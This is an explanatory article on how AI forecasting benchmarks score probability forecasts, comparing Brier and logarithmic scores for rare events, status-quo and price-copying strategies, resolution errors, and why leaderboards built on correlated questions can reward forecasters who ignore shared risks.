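# Status-quo forecasts, scoring rules and rare events in AI forecasting benchmarks

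## What do AI forecasting benchmarks score, and what is a status-quo forecast?

In AI forecasting benchmarks, researchers ask AI systems for the probability of future events and score the answers once the outcomes are known. A typical question is whether a war between two named countries will begin within the next 90 days. Researchers like these tests because the answers don't exist yet when a system makes its forecast, so nobody can leak them. The scores are used in public rankings of AI models, some of which also include skilled human forecasters.

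A status-quo forecast gives a dramatic event, such as a war, coup or pandemic, a probability at or near zero whatever the details of the question. Most of the dramatic events in forecasting questions do not happen, so a system that always made this forecast would be close to right most of the time, even with no information about the countries or viruses involved. But the forecast is no use to someone preparing for a war, because it is the same in the week before the invasion as in any other week. If benchmarks rank systems highly for making status-quo forecasts, the top systems may be poor at predicting the rare, damaging events for which warnings are most useful.

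Whether rankings reward status-quo forecasts is an empirical question, and some evidence suggests that models instead give rare events too much probability.

### From a question to a score

Before anyone can score an answer to the war question, somebody has to decide what counts as a war, which source settles the matter and by what date. These decisions are the resolution criteria, and a question "resolves" to yes or no when the organisers apply them. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give an example from September 2025 in *How well can large language models predict the future?* It asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties, including at least one death, between 2 June and 30 September of that year. The question doesn't use the word "war", and it would resolve to no after a border clash with 90 casualties, just as it would after complete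 peace.

The AI system submits a probability forecast *f* between 0 and 1, say 0.10 for our war. When the question resolves, the organisers code the outcome *o* as 1 if the war began and 0 if it did not, and a scoring rule turns the two numbers into a score. The Brier score is (*f* − *o*)², so this forecast scores 0.01 if peace holds and 0.81 if war comes. Lower is better, and anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores ln 0.90 = −0.11 for peace and ln 0.10 = −2.30 for war. Closer to zero is better, and there is no lower limit, so a forecaster who gave the war a probability of 0 scores minus infinity if it begins.

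A single question is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, so suppose there are 100 questions and ten resolve to yes. The base rate, the share of comparable questions in which the event occurred, is then 10%. Three forecasters answer all 100. The first gives every question 0%, and the second gives every question 10%. The third has done some research, and gives 5% to 80 of the questions (four of which resolve to yes) and 40% to the other 20 (six of which do).

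| | Always 0 | Always 10% | 5% or 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Average Brier score | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.082 |
| Average logarithmic score | minus infinity | −0.325 | −0.285 |
| Calibration error | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed share of yeses, with forecasts grouped by stated probability and each group weighted by its size. The forecaster who researched the questions has no gap in the 5% group and a gap of ten percentage points in the 40% group, which holds a fifth of the questions, so the error is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02. The forecaster who always said 10% is perfectly calibrated, despite giving no information about which wars were coming.

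Discrimination, which calibration does not measure, is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that are more likely. The table reports it as the chance that a randomly chosen question that resolved yes received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question that resolved no, with ties counting half. A forecaster who gives every question the same probability scores 0.50.

A skill score compares a forecaster's Brier score with that of a simple reference forecast. It equals one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the reference's. With the base rate as the reference, the forecaster who did the research has a skill score of 1 − 0.082/0.090, or about 9%.

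A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if any other forecast gives a worse one. The Brier score, where lower is better, is strictly proper. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term doesn't depend on *f*, and the second is zero only when *f* equals *p*.

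Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way, fails that test because an honest probability scores the same as any other on the same side of 50%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an event whose true probability is 0.6. Alice says 0.6 and Bob says 1. Both lean towards yes, so both have an expected accuracy of 60%, although Bob is overconfident. Their expected Brier scores do differ, at 0.24 for Alice and 0.40 for Bob. In the table above, all three forecasters lean towards no on all 100 questions, so they too have the same accuracy.

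Dropping the square or logarithm and scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened would make things worse. If a war has a true probability of 10%, a forecaster who says 10% has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, while one who says 0% has an expected score of 0.90. The rule is improper because it rewards forecasters for rounding small risks down to zero.

### Where the questions come from

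The three benchmarks most relevant here all use scores based on proper scoring rules, but they get their questions from quite different sources.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, which the organisers take from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, platforms where people bet on events or post probabilities. That list may have grown, since a sample of ForecastBench questions in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) includes one about SpaceX launches that came from Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events. The other half are dataset questions, which software writes by filling in templates from regularly updated data, such as the conflict database ACLED, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia tables.

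In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a dataset question comes with up to eight deadlines, from seven days to ten years away, and the organisers check the latest data at each one. A market question resolves when its platform resolves it. Until then, the organisers score each forecast provisionally by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. One market question asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and for years the only way to score well on it may be to agree with the crowd.

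*Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes the benchmark's timetable. The organisers draw the questions ten days before forecasts are due, publish them on the due date and give teams 24 hours to respond. Resolution starts after 14 days, and a system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days. The ranking weights market and dataset questions equally and adjusts Brier scores for difficulty, so a miss on a hard question is penalised less. Since March 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the headline score has been a "Brier Index" from 0 to 100%, on which always forecasting a 50% probability scores 50%. The new scale doesn't change the order of the forecasters.

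ForecastBench also compares AI models with superforecasters, people selected for their record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Their last round was in 2024. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for that autumn, along with updated dataset questions and a new type of question answered with quantiles.

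Metaculus, a platform whose members post probabilities on public questions, runs FutureEval, which includes a model leaderboard and a bot tournament. For the leaderboard, Metaculus gives all major AI models the same simple prompt on most of its open questions. The tournament, held three times a year with a $50,000 prize pool, is for outside developers who enter their own systems. Metaculus planned on 300 to 500 questions a season, mostly from its regular feed, plus a "MiniBench" every two weeks of about 60 questions that software creates and resolves from public data. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus counted 173 bots and 297 scored questions, 99 of which were also answered by a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports 274 bots in the summer season.

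FutureEval includes yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions, and questions that require a probability distribution over a number, such as Tesla's deliveries in a quarter. The scores are essentially differences between forecasters' logarithmic scores. For example, if a bot gives a war a 10% chance and a rival gives it 20%, the bot scores ln 0.90 − ln 0.80 = 0.12 higher than the rival if the war doesn't happen, and 0.69 lower if it does.

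Prophet Arena, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, takes its events from Kalshi and adds 20 a day. An "event" is a broad question, such as who will win the NBA championship, and it contains yes-or-no "markets", one for each team. Their paper covers 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, with 72,136 markets, or about 53 per event. Sport accounts for 76% of the events and politics for 7%. Every model receives the same search results and current market prices. The organisers discard forecasts made within three hours of resolution, when accuracy depends mostly on having the latest news. They report the Brier score, calibration error and the return a trader would have made by betting on the forecasts. *ForeDreamer* (2026) uses a later snapshot of the collection, with 1,200 resolved questions in eight categories, from weather to politics.

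### Four strategies that people lump together

The complaint that benchmarks reward "predicting no change" can refer to at least four forecasting habits, which require different information and give different answers to the same question.

A forecaster can answer nearly zero to every question without knowing anything about it. This suits the war question and any other question where "yes" means change, but not questions where "yes" means that things stay the same. For example, ForecastBench has asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre individual medley world record a month later. A forecaster who says 1% to everything would score very badly on that question if she still held it.

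A forecaster who always gives the base rate needs a record of similar cases, which might put the war question at 10%. Other questions have base rates far from zero. One ForecastBench template produces questions on whether an economic series, such as expected inflation over the next 30 years, will be higher in a year. If such a series rises about half the time, the base-rate forecaster says 50% and can expect a Brier score of 0.25, while the near-zero forecaster can expect 0.50.

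A persistence forecast is a prediction that a measured quantity will keep its present value, so the forecaster needs to know that value. ForecastBench's prompts for dataset questions include the current figure, typically about ten days old. Persistence gets McIntosh right. It also gives a definite answer to another real question, whether riots in the Philippines over a 30-day window would exceed their average for the past year. If the latest count is above the average, the answer is yes. On the war question, when the countries are at peace, a persistence forecast and a near-zero forecast give the same answer, which is probably why people confuse them.

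Price copying means submitting the market's or crowd's current probability as one's own. Bastani and colleagues found several models doing this. When the prompt included the market forecast, the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with it, and on 26 of 122 questions the model submitted the exact market value. With these forecasts, it ranked first on market questions. (The organisers also keep a separate "Baseline" leaderboard, for which they withhold the prices.) Copying is a strong strategy, and most of the ForecastBench entries in Dominus (2026), *The Copier Line*, scored worse than the price they were given. Copying differs from forecasting no change, because a copier says 60% if traders give the war a 60% probability. As with the other habits, a good score need not reflect any analysis by the model.

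People also confuse "nothing changes" with "the trend continues". The two forecasts are nearly the same for a quantity that barely moves, but they differ widely for one that doubles every six months. If that quantity is 100 today, a persistence forecast, which assumes nothing changes, implies that it will not pass 150 within six months, while a trend forecast implies that it will reach 200.

Questions about AI progress are an awkward case for status-quo forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI solved one within months. No AI had done so before, so persistence and the historical base rate both favored "no", while the speed at which AI systems were improving was a reason to give a higher probability.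 A single surprise does not prove that 5% was a bad forecast, since one in twenty events given that probability should happen, but Alexander complains that forecasters have missed in the same direction every year.

### Gaming and selection

A benchmark could fill up with status-quo forecasts in two ways, and only one of them involves anybody trying to cheat.

Gaming means deliberately submitting a forecast you don't believe in order to rank higher. For example, a developer who thinks a war has a 10% chance might submit 0% after working out that a lower number will do better in the ranking. A proper scoring rule removes this motive for someone who only wants the best expected score, though a prize for first place can bring it back. Organisers also guard against other tricks. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. ForecastBench fills in the crowd's forecast whenever a model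 leaves a market question blank, so that nobody gains an edge by scraping the platforms' websites.

Developers can select for status-quo forecasts without intending to. They try many prompts and models, keep whichever scores best on questions that have already resolved, and repeat. Suppose a developer tests two prompts on 20 questions about wars and coups, each with a true probability of 10%. One prompt makes the model forecast 10% every time, and the other makes it forecast 0%. If the events are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If none happens, the zero prompt gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the calibrated prompt gets 0.01, so an honest developer keeps the worse prompt. This mistake is less likely with larger test sets. With 100 independent questions, the zero prompt scores better only if fewer than five events happen, which has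 a probability of around 2%.

There is pressure of this kind. After each season, Metaculus surveys the people who build the bots and compares their design choices with their results. Metaculus's *What AI forecasting strategy works best* covers 48 entrants from spring 2026. That season, one of Metaculus's own bots, which ran the older model GPT-4.1 and had "optimized prompt" in its name, placed seventh of 65, ahead of a bot running the newer GPT-5.2. The margins of error overlap heavily, so the prompt may not be the reason. None of this shows that the pressure pushes bots towards forecasting no change.

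Leaning on the status quo can also be sound advice. Metaculus's standard prompt for yes-or-no questions has the model write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for no and for yes. It then adds that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". If a model overestimates the chance of change, this reminder should make its probabilities more accurate. It would worsen the probabilities of a model that already underestimates change, though that model's score might still improve over a few months in which little happens.

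## What does a proper scoring rule charge for ignoring a rare event?

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who gives every war a probability of 0 can't expect to beat one who states the true probabilities. But the gap between their scores can be tiny, and it can take hundreds of questions to detect. The size of the gap and the number of questions needed both depend on which proper rule the organisers choose.

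### The penalty under the Brier score

If a war has a true probability *q* of starting within 90 days and a forecaster states *f*, the expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)².

Even a forecaster who knows *q* exactly should expect to score *q*(1 − *q*), since nobody knows whether the war will start. Forecasting *f* instead of *q* adds a penalty of (*f* − *q*)² to the expected score.

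The penalty is very small when *q* is small. If the war has a 2% chance, a forecaster who says 2% has an expected score of 0.0196 and one who says 0 has an expected score of 0.0200, a penalty of 0.0004. Saying 60% about an election that is really 50-50 carries a penalty of 0.01, the same as ignoring 25 separate 2% risks of war.

The expected penalty is also the same for errors of equal size in either direction, so a forecast of 4% for a 2% risk does as badly as a forecast of 0. Anyone who says more than 4% does worse than the person who ruled the war out. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, point out that for any event with a true probability below one half, a forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice that probability. They illustrate the scores with a true probability of 0.1%, comparable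 to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before the one that struck in 2009. If 0.1% was right, a seismologist who said 0.3% would have had a worse expected score than one who said an earthquake was impossible.

In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) finds it unacceptable that the Brier score can favour a forecast of 0 for an event that sometimes happens. In his example, the event happens one time in ten, and two forecasters give it probabilities of 0 and 25%. Their penalties are 0.01 and 0.0225, so the forecast of 0 scores better. Jewson calls that forecast "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens fairly often.

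On average, a status-quo forecast can't score better than the true probability, but it can score better than a forecast that overstates the risk. If AI models overstate the probability of rare events by more than a factor of two, a system that always answers 0 will tend to outrank them on those questions.

The figure of 0.0004 assumes that all the wars were equally likely. Suppose instead that 49 of the 50 questions have a 1% chance and one has a 51% chance, because an army has massed on a border. The average chance is still 2%, but the average penalty for always saying 0 is the average of *q*², which is now 0.0053, about 13 times as high. On average, the Brier score penalises a forecaster only slightly for ignoring a vague background risk, and much more for ignoring a war that the evidence had made likely.

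Seismologists have used a score that rewarded understatement, called the parimutuel gambling score. Forecasters in effect bet their probabilities against each other, and each one's reward depends on how their forecast compares with the average. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper whenever more than two forecasts compete. It also fails when researchers rank forecasts by how each does against a common reference. If the true probability is 0.1% and the reference forecast is 0.4%, a forecast of 0 has the highest expected reward, because a forecast below an inflated average gains a little each time the event doesn't happen. Metaculus also scores AI forecasters relative to their rivals, but it uses differences between logarithmic scores. A forecaster can't change a rival's score, so stating the true probability is still optimal.

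### How long luck can hide the penalty

The scores so far are expected scores, but a benchmark scores forecasts on what actually happened. Suppose a war has probability *q* = 2%, and one forecaster says 0 while an honest one says 2%. If the war doesn't start, the forecaster who said 0 does better by *q*², or 0.0004. If it does start, the honest forecaster does better by 2*q* − *q*², or 0.0396, which is 99 times as much. Over many such questions, the honest forecaster has the better total if more than half the expected number of wars start.

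With 50 independent questions at 2%, the expected number of wars is one, and one is enough to put the honest forecaster ahead. But the chance of no war is 0.98^50, or 36%, so in more than a third of such rounds a forecaster with no information beats one who knew every probability exactly.

To work out how many questions would settle the matter, compare the honest forecaster's average lead with the noise around it. The lead is *q*² per question. The two possible results on a question differ by 2*q*, so the standard deviation is 2*q*√(*q*(1 − *q*)), and the standard error over *n* questions is that figure divided by √*n*. For the lead to equal two standard errors, *n* must be

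16(1 − *q*)/*q*.

At *q* = 2%, this takes 784 questions. The honest forecaster's lead would be 0.0004 with a standard error of 0.0002, and the zero forecast would still have about a 1% chance of coming out ahead. Those questions should include around 16 wars. For small *q* the number of events required is always about 16, so an event with a 0.1% chance needs nearly 16,000 questions.

For comparison, it takes 400 coin-flip questions to expose a forecaster who always says 60%, so rare events are not uniquely hard to learn from. However, a benchmark with 784 questions about rare events is much harder to assemble than one with 400 coin-flip questions. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but one regional war can decide a dozen of them at once, so even more questions are needed.

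Serafini and colleagues ran a similar calculation for earthquakes. They compared a forecast of 0.1% with one a third as large across 10,000 map squares, all with the same true probability. When 0.1% was correct, the confidence interval for the difference in Brier scores favored it only 21% of the time. The interval was inconclusive in 79% of cases and almost never favored the wrong forecast.

One way around the problem is to use many outcomes instead of one. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) asks AI models about simulated worlds, including cities in Micropolis, an open-source release of the game SimCity. The researchers pause a city, give the models a written report on its condition, and then run the city forward 1,000 times with different random seeds. If a disaster happens in 20 of the runs, *q* is 2%, and they can calculate (*f* − *q*)² directly. This produced 940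 tail questions from 15 cities, each about an event that happened in at least one run but no more than 5% of them.

This removes most of the luck, but some remains for the lowest probabilities. An event with a true probability of 0.1% occurs once in 1,000 runs on average, and has a 37% chance of not occurring in any of them. Lee and colleagues exclude questions with no occurrences from the tail set. The models also have less information than the simulator, which may account for part of their penalty.

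### The penalty under the logarithmic score

With the sign of the logarithmic score reversed, so that lower is better, the expected loss from stating *f* is −*q* ln *f* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *f*). Its slope is zero only at *f* = *q*, so honesty is again optimal. Subtracting the honest forecaster's loss leaves the penalty:

*q* ln(*q*/*f*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *f*)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a stated distribution is from the true one. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Lee and colleagues use the divergence for their tail questions and report it in bits.

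The table compares the two penalties.

| True probability | Forecast | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.0004 | infinite |
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.00036 | 0.041 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| 2% | 4% | 0.0004 | 0.006 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.0064 | 0.051 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

The Brier score penalizes a forecast of 0.1% for a 2% risk about one twenty-eighth as much as the coin-flip error, while the logarithmic score penalizes it twice as much as that error. The ranking of forecasts also changes under the logarithmic score, where 4% does much better than 0.1%, and a forecast has to be as high as about 9% to do as badly. The scores differ because the Brier score depends on the difference between the forecast and the true probability, while the logarithmic score depends mainly on their ratio, and 0.1% is too low by a factor of 20.

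Under the logarithmic score, a single war ruins the total of a forecaster who gives every question a probability of 0. A forecaster who gives every question 0.1% risks much less, and still beats the honest forecaster in the 36% of 50-question rounds without a war, as under the Brier score. Separating these two forecasters by two standard errors takes about 420 questions under the logarithmic score and about 870 under the Brier score, which is a real but not dramatic improvement. Serafini and colleagues found the same in their earthquake comparison, where the logarithmic score identified the correct forecast 30% of the time instead of 21%.

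No scoring rule can penalise a forecaster for ignoring an event that didn't happen in the sample. Jewson recommends ranking forecasters by likelihood, the product of the probabilities they gave to what happened, which produces the same order as the logarithmic score. He claims that when an event has a one-in-ten chance, a forecast of 25% beats a forecast of 0 in every possible sample, but this is false if the event never occurs. With ten forecasts, that has a probability of 35%, and the forecast of 0 then has a perfect likelihood of 1.

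### Clipping and wrongly resolved questions

An infinite penalty is awkward in practice because a single one makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts are. A common remedy is clipping, which raises any forecast below a set floor to that floor and lowers any forecast above a set ceiling to that ceiling.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, clipped forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% when they trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast, with the score on each question as its reward. The worst possible logarithmic score was therefore −6.9. They acknowledge that this weakens the penalty for overconfidence at the low end. With this clipping, a forecast of 0 on our 2% war has an expected score only 0.041 nats worse than a forecast of 2%. If the floor were 1%, the difference would be only 0.004 nats. For an event rarer than the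 floor, such as a pandemic with a one-in-10,000 chance in a given month, a forecaster gains nothing by distinguishing it from an impossible one.

Questions can also be resolved wrongly. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note that the betting platform Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions in mistaken or disputed ways. They also cite an error rate of 1–5% for questions that an AI search tool resolved automatically, which is as high as the probabilities of many of the rare events discussed here.

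Suppose each outcome has a chance *η* of being recorded incorrectly. An event with true probability *q* is then recorded as a yes with probability *η* + (1 − 2*η*)*q*. With a 1% error rate, an event with a 0.1% chance of happening has a 1.1% chance of being recorded as a yes, and most of the recorded yeses are errors. A forecaster who correctly says 0.1% has an expected logarithmic score about 0.016 nats per question worse than one who says 1.1%, nearly as large a loss as from a ten-point error on a coin flip.

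Paleka and colleagues prove that when some outcomes are wrong, a forecaster can do better by refusing to give extreme answers. They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compare an honest forecaster with one who raises every forecast below some threshold *t* to *t* and lowers every forecast above 1 − *t* to 1 − *t*. The best threshold is 2*η*/(1 + 2*η*), where *η* is the share of outcomes that are wrong. This is about 2% if *η* is 1%, and about 9% if *η* is 5%. The gain is small, but a forecaster who adopts the 9% threshold forecasts 9% for every event less likely than that, and so gives the same answer for a remote risk and a serious one.

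The scoring rule is still technically proper in this example. It rewards forecasters for predicting what the organisers will record, which is no longer the same as what will happen.

These errors push forecasts away from 0, so they work against status-quo forecasts. But in practice, one kind of error may be more common than the other. If an automated resolver searches the news for a coup in a small country and finds nothing, it will probably record a no, even if the coup took place. If half of real events go unrecorded and there are no false alarms, the best forecast for an event with a 2% chance is 1%. Missed events therefore favour status-quo forecasts, and a benchmark's overall error rate doesn't show whether missed events or false alarms are more common.

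### Rare events in a mixed set of questions

Most benchmarks average scores across rare events and events that are about as likely as not. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who always gives the base rate has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second.

Suppose one forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips. Her average score is (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. A second forecaster knows only the base rate of the rare events but cuts his score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15. His average is about 0.099, which is clearly better. An organisation that chose between them by average Brier score would pick him and get no warning of any rare event.

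His skill is greater than it looks, because to score 0.15 he has to sort the coin flips into groups with chances of roughly 82% and 18%. But he could match her perfect foresight with less skill, by sorting them into groups at about 72% and 28%.

Paleka and colleagues go further and claim that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. With equal numbers of each kind of question, this is true only if the rare events have a base rate below about 1%. Telling 40% from 60% improves the score on those questions by 0.01 compared with always forecasting 50%, while perfect foresight of events with a 5% base rate improves the score on them by 0.0475. Wars between two named countries and engineered pandemics would usually have a base rate below 1% over a few months.

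The logarithmic score narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the second forecaster sorts the coin flips into the same 82% and 18% groups, his average loss is 0.338, against 0.347 for the forecaster who foresaw every rare event. Switching rules therefore helps, but reporting rare events separately helps more, because forecasters then can't offset failure on rare events with success on other questions.

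Separate reporting needs a suitable measure, and calibration isn't one. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave in which 100 cardinals elect one of themselves pope, with one forecasting question per cardinal. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The observed rate is 20% among the front-runners, where she forecast 10%, and 0% among the rest, where she forecast 0.5%. Her calibration is therefore worse, even though her forecasts are more useful.

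A third forecaster gives every cardinal a probability of 0, in effect predicting that nobody will become pope. This forecaster's calibration error is 0.01 and the well-informed forecaster's is 0.00975, so calibration hardly distinguishes the two.

| | 1% for everyone | Five front-runners | 0 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Average Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 | 0.0100 |
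| Average logarithmic score | −0.056 | −0.032 | minus infinity |

Both proper rules rank the three forecasts sensibly. The front-runner forecast beats the base rate by 14% on the Brier score and by 43% on the logarithmic score. Part of the calibration problem is sample size. With a single conclave, the observed rate among five front-runners can only be 0 or 20%, so a forecast of 10% will look wrong. Over many conclaves, the well-informed forecaster's calibration error would shrink towards zero if her probabilities were right, but the base-rate forecaster would still look just as well calibrated.

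### Which rule is right?

Forecasting researchers have argued for decades over which of the two rules is better, and rare events are a large part of the disagreement.

The main case for the Brier score, or quadratic score, comes from the economist Reinhard Selten, who wanted to compare theories that predict the results of experiments. His *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998) proves that only the quadratic rule, apart from changes of scale, meets four conditions. Honesty must be optimal, and the score must not change when outcomes are relabelled or when an outcome with no chance of happening is added. The fourth condition is that the penalty for stating *f* when the truth is *q* must equal the penalty for stating *q* when the truth is *f*. Otherwise, when two theories disagree, the rule would favour one of them before any results came in.

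The logarithmic score fails the fourth condition. Forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 2% raises the expected penalty by 0.041 nats, but forecasting 2% when the true probability is 0.1% raises it by only 0.016. Selten also objected that the logarithmic score is far too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. If a theory assigns zero probability to an event that has a one-in-a-million chance, and the event happens once, the theory gets the worst possible score however well it predicted everything else.

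In *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, written for meteorologists, Benedetti (2010) derived the logarithmic score from different conditions. These were that scores be additive, that the rule be strictly proper, and that a score depend only on the probability given to the observed outcome. The last condition, called locality, means that if Brazil wins the World Cup, a forecaster's score shouldn't depend on how they divided the remaining probability between France and Spain. The Brier score violates this condition. Du (2020) also relies on locality in recommending that evaluations always include the logarithmic score.

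Locality is a reasonable requirement when there are many possible outcomes, but it can't settle which scoring rule to use for yes-or-no questions. A forecaster who gives war a 2% chance has also given peace 98%, which leaves no probability to divide among other outcomes, so the Brier score is local too. Most questions in AI forecasting benchmarks are yes-or-no questions.

Benedetti also shows that for single events the Brier score is equivalent to a second-order approximation of the logarithmic score. A quadratic curve can follow a logarithm closely over the middle of the range, but it stays finite at zero, where the logarithm goes to minus infinity. The two rules therefore differ most on forecasts near 0 and 1, including all status-quo forecasts.

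Axioms seem unlikely to settle this, because the two sides disagree about how bad it is to call a small risk impossible. Selten's condition makes more sense for someone comparing theories of how people behave in a laboratory, where neither mistake hurts anyone, than for someone deciding whether to evacuate a city. Serafini and colleagues suggest using the logarithmic score where forecasts set off alarms and overconfidence may lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) likewise favours the logarithmic score for rare, damaging events such as droughts in Britain. When two forecasts miss the truth by the same amount in opposite directions, the Brier score ranks them equally, while the logarithmic score ranks the less certain one higher.

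On that reasoning, the logarithmic score is the better choice for questions about wars and pandemics, provided the outcomes are recorded accurately and the floor is well below the probabilities of those events. Without accurate records, Selten's complaint is serious, because a single clerical error could ruin a good forecaster's score. Neither rule accounts for how much damage an event would do, which would require weighting the questions or the scores.

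There is less evidence on whether the choice of scoring rule changes how AI models forecast. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of the same model on 7,076 questions, using different proper rules as the reward, then tested them on 965 others. The copy trained on the logarithmic score had a lower calibration error (0.043) than the copy trained on the Brier score (0.057). The Brier-trained copy was slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and the two copies' average Brier scores were nearly identical, at 0.165. But 28.5% of the test questions resolved to yes, so the experiment provides little evidence about events with a 2% chance.

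Their training method suggests how a model could learn to make status-quo forecasts under either rule. The model produces eight forecasts for each question, and training reinforces those that score better than the group's average. When a question about a 2% risk resolves to no, the lowest forecast always gets the most reinforcement. Training favors higher forecasts only when such a question resolves to yes, and there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 such questions in a training set would.

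In their simulated worlds, Lee and colleagues score questions between 5% and 95% with the Brier penalty and tail questions with the logarithmic penalty. In Micropolis, however, they told the models that the Brier score would apply to all yes-or-no questions. An honest forecaster would give the same answers under either rule, but Lee and colleagues have not tested whether AI models do.

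## Why can a leaderboard favour forecasters who ignore shared risks?

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only from forecasters who want the best expected score. Those who want to finish first should instead maximise their chance of beating everyone else. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. One forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance, and her only rival thinks 90%. If both report these numbers, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen. By her own estimate, this raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80%, even though she expects a worse score.

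### One shock behind a hundred questions

Suppose a benchmark asks 100 questions about a region, such as whether an airport will close or a currency will collapse. All of them resolve to yes if a war starts, which has a 5% chance of happening, and to no otherwise. Of the 20 entrants, 19 honestly say 5% to every question and one says 0%. The table gives their average Brier scores and those of someone who says 100%.

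| Forecast on every question | No war (95% chance) | War (5% chance) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

The entrant who says 0 has a worse expected score than the honest entrants, as the scoring rule is designed to ensure, but comes first in 95% of rounds. If this entrant had said 5% like the others, all 20 would have tied, and a random tie-break would have given each a 5% chance of first place.

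The result depends on the questions sharing a cause. If 100 independent events each have a 5% chance, forecasting 0% for all of them beats forecasting 5% only if two or fewer happen, which has a probability of about 12%. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) point out in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* that perfectly correlated questions carry no more information than one question, and that 500 questions in blocks of ten carry only as much as 50.

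Switching to the logarithmic score doesn't help either. The entrant who gave war a probability of 0 would score minus infinity if it broke out, but an entrant who cares only about first place loses nothing by finishing last instead of second.

Paleka and colleagues make the same point with a hidden coin flip. If the coin lands heads, every question has a two-thirds chance of resolving to yes, and if it lands tails, a one-third chance. Nobody sees the coin, so the honest forecast is 50% for every question. One rival bets on heads by always forecasting two-thirds, and another bets on tails by always forecasting one-third. The rival who guessed the coin correctly has an expected logarithmic score of −0.64 per question, compared with −0.69 for the honest forecaster and −0.87 for the other rival.

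Adding questions lowers the honest forecaster's chance of winning. The honest forecaster wins only if the share of yeses falls between about 41.5% and 58.5%, which happens in 14% of contests with ten questions and about 4% with 100. In a real benchmark, the hidden coin could be a presidential election that affects dozens of policy questions.

### When it pays to bet on upheaval

For the same reason, a leaderboard can reward a bold forecast of change. In a contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, 508 people gave probabilities for 71 yes-or-no questions about 2022. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, explains in the blog's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) that he thought the other entrants were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also disrupt inflation and asset prices. So he gave all these outcomes higher probabilities than he would have given each one in isolation.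 He was willing to take the risk because "last place was no worse than second", and he believes he would have done much worse than average if Russia hadn't invaded.

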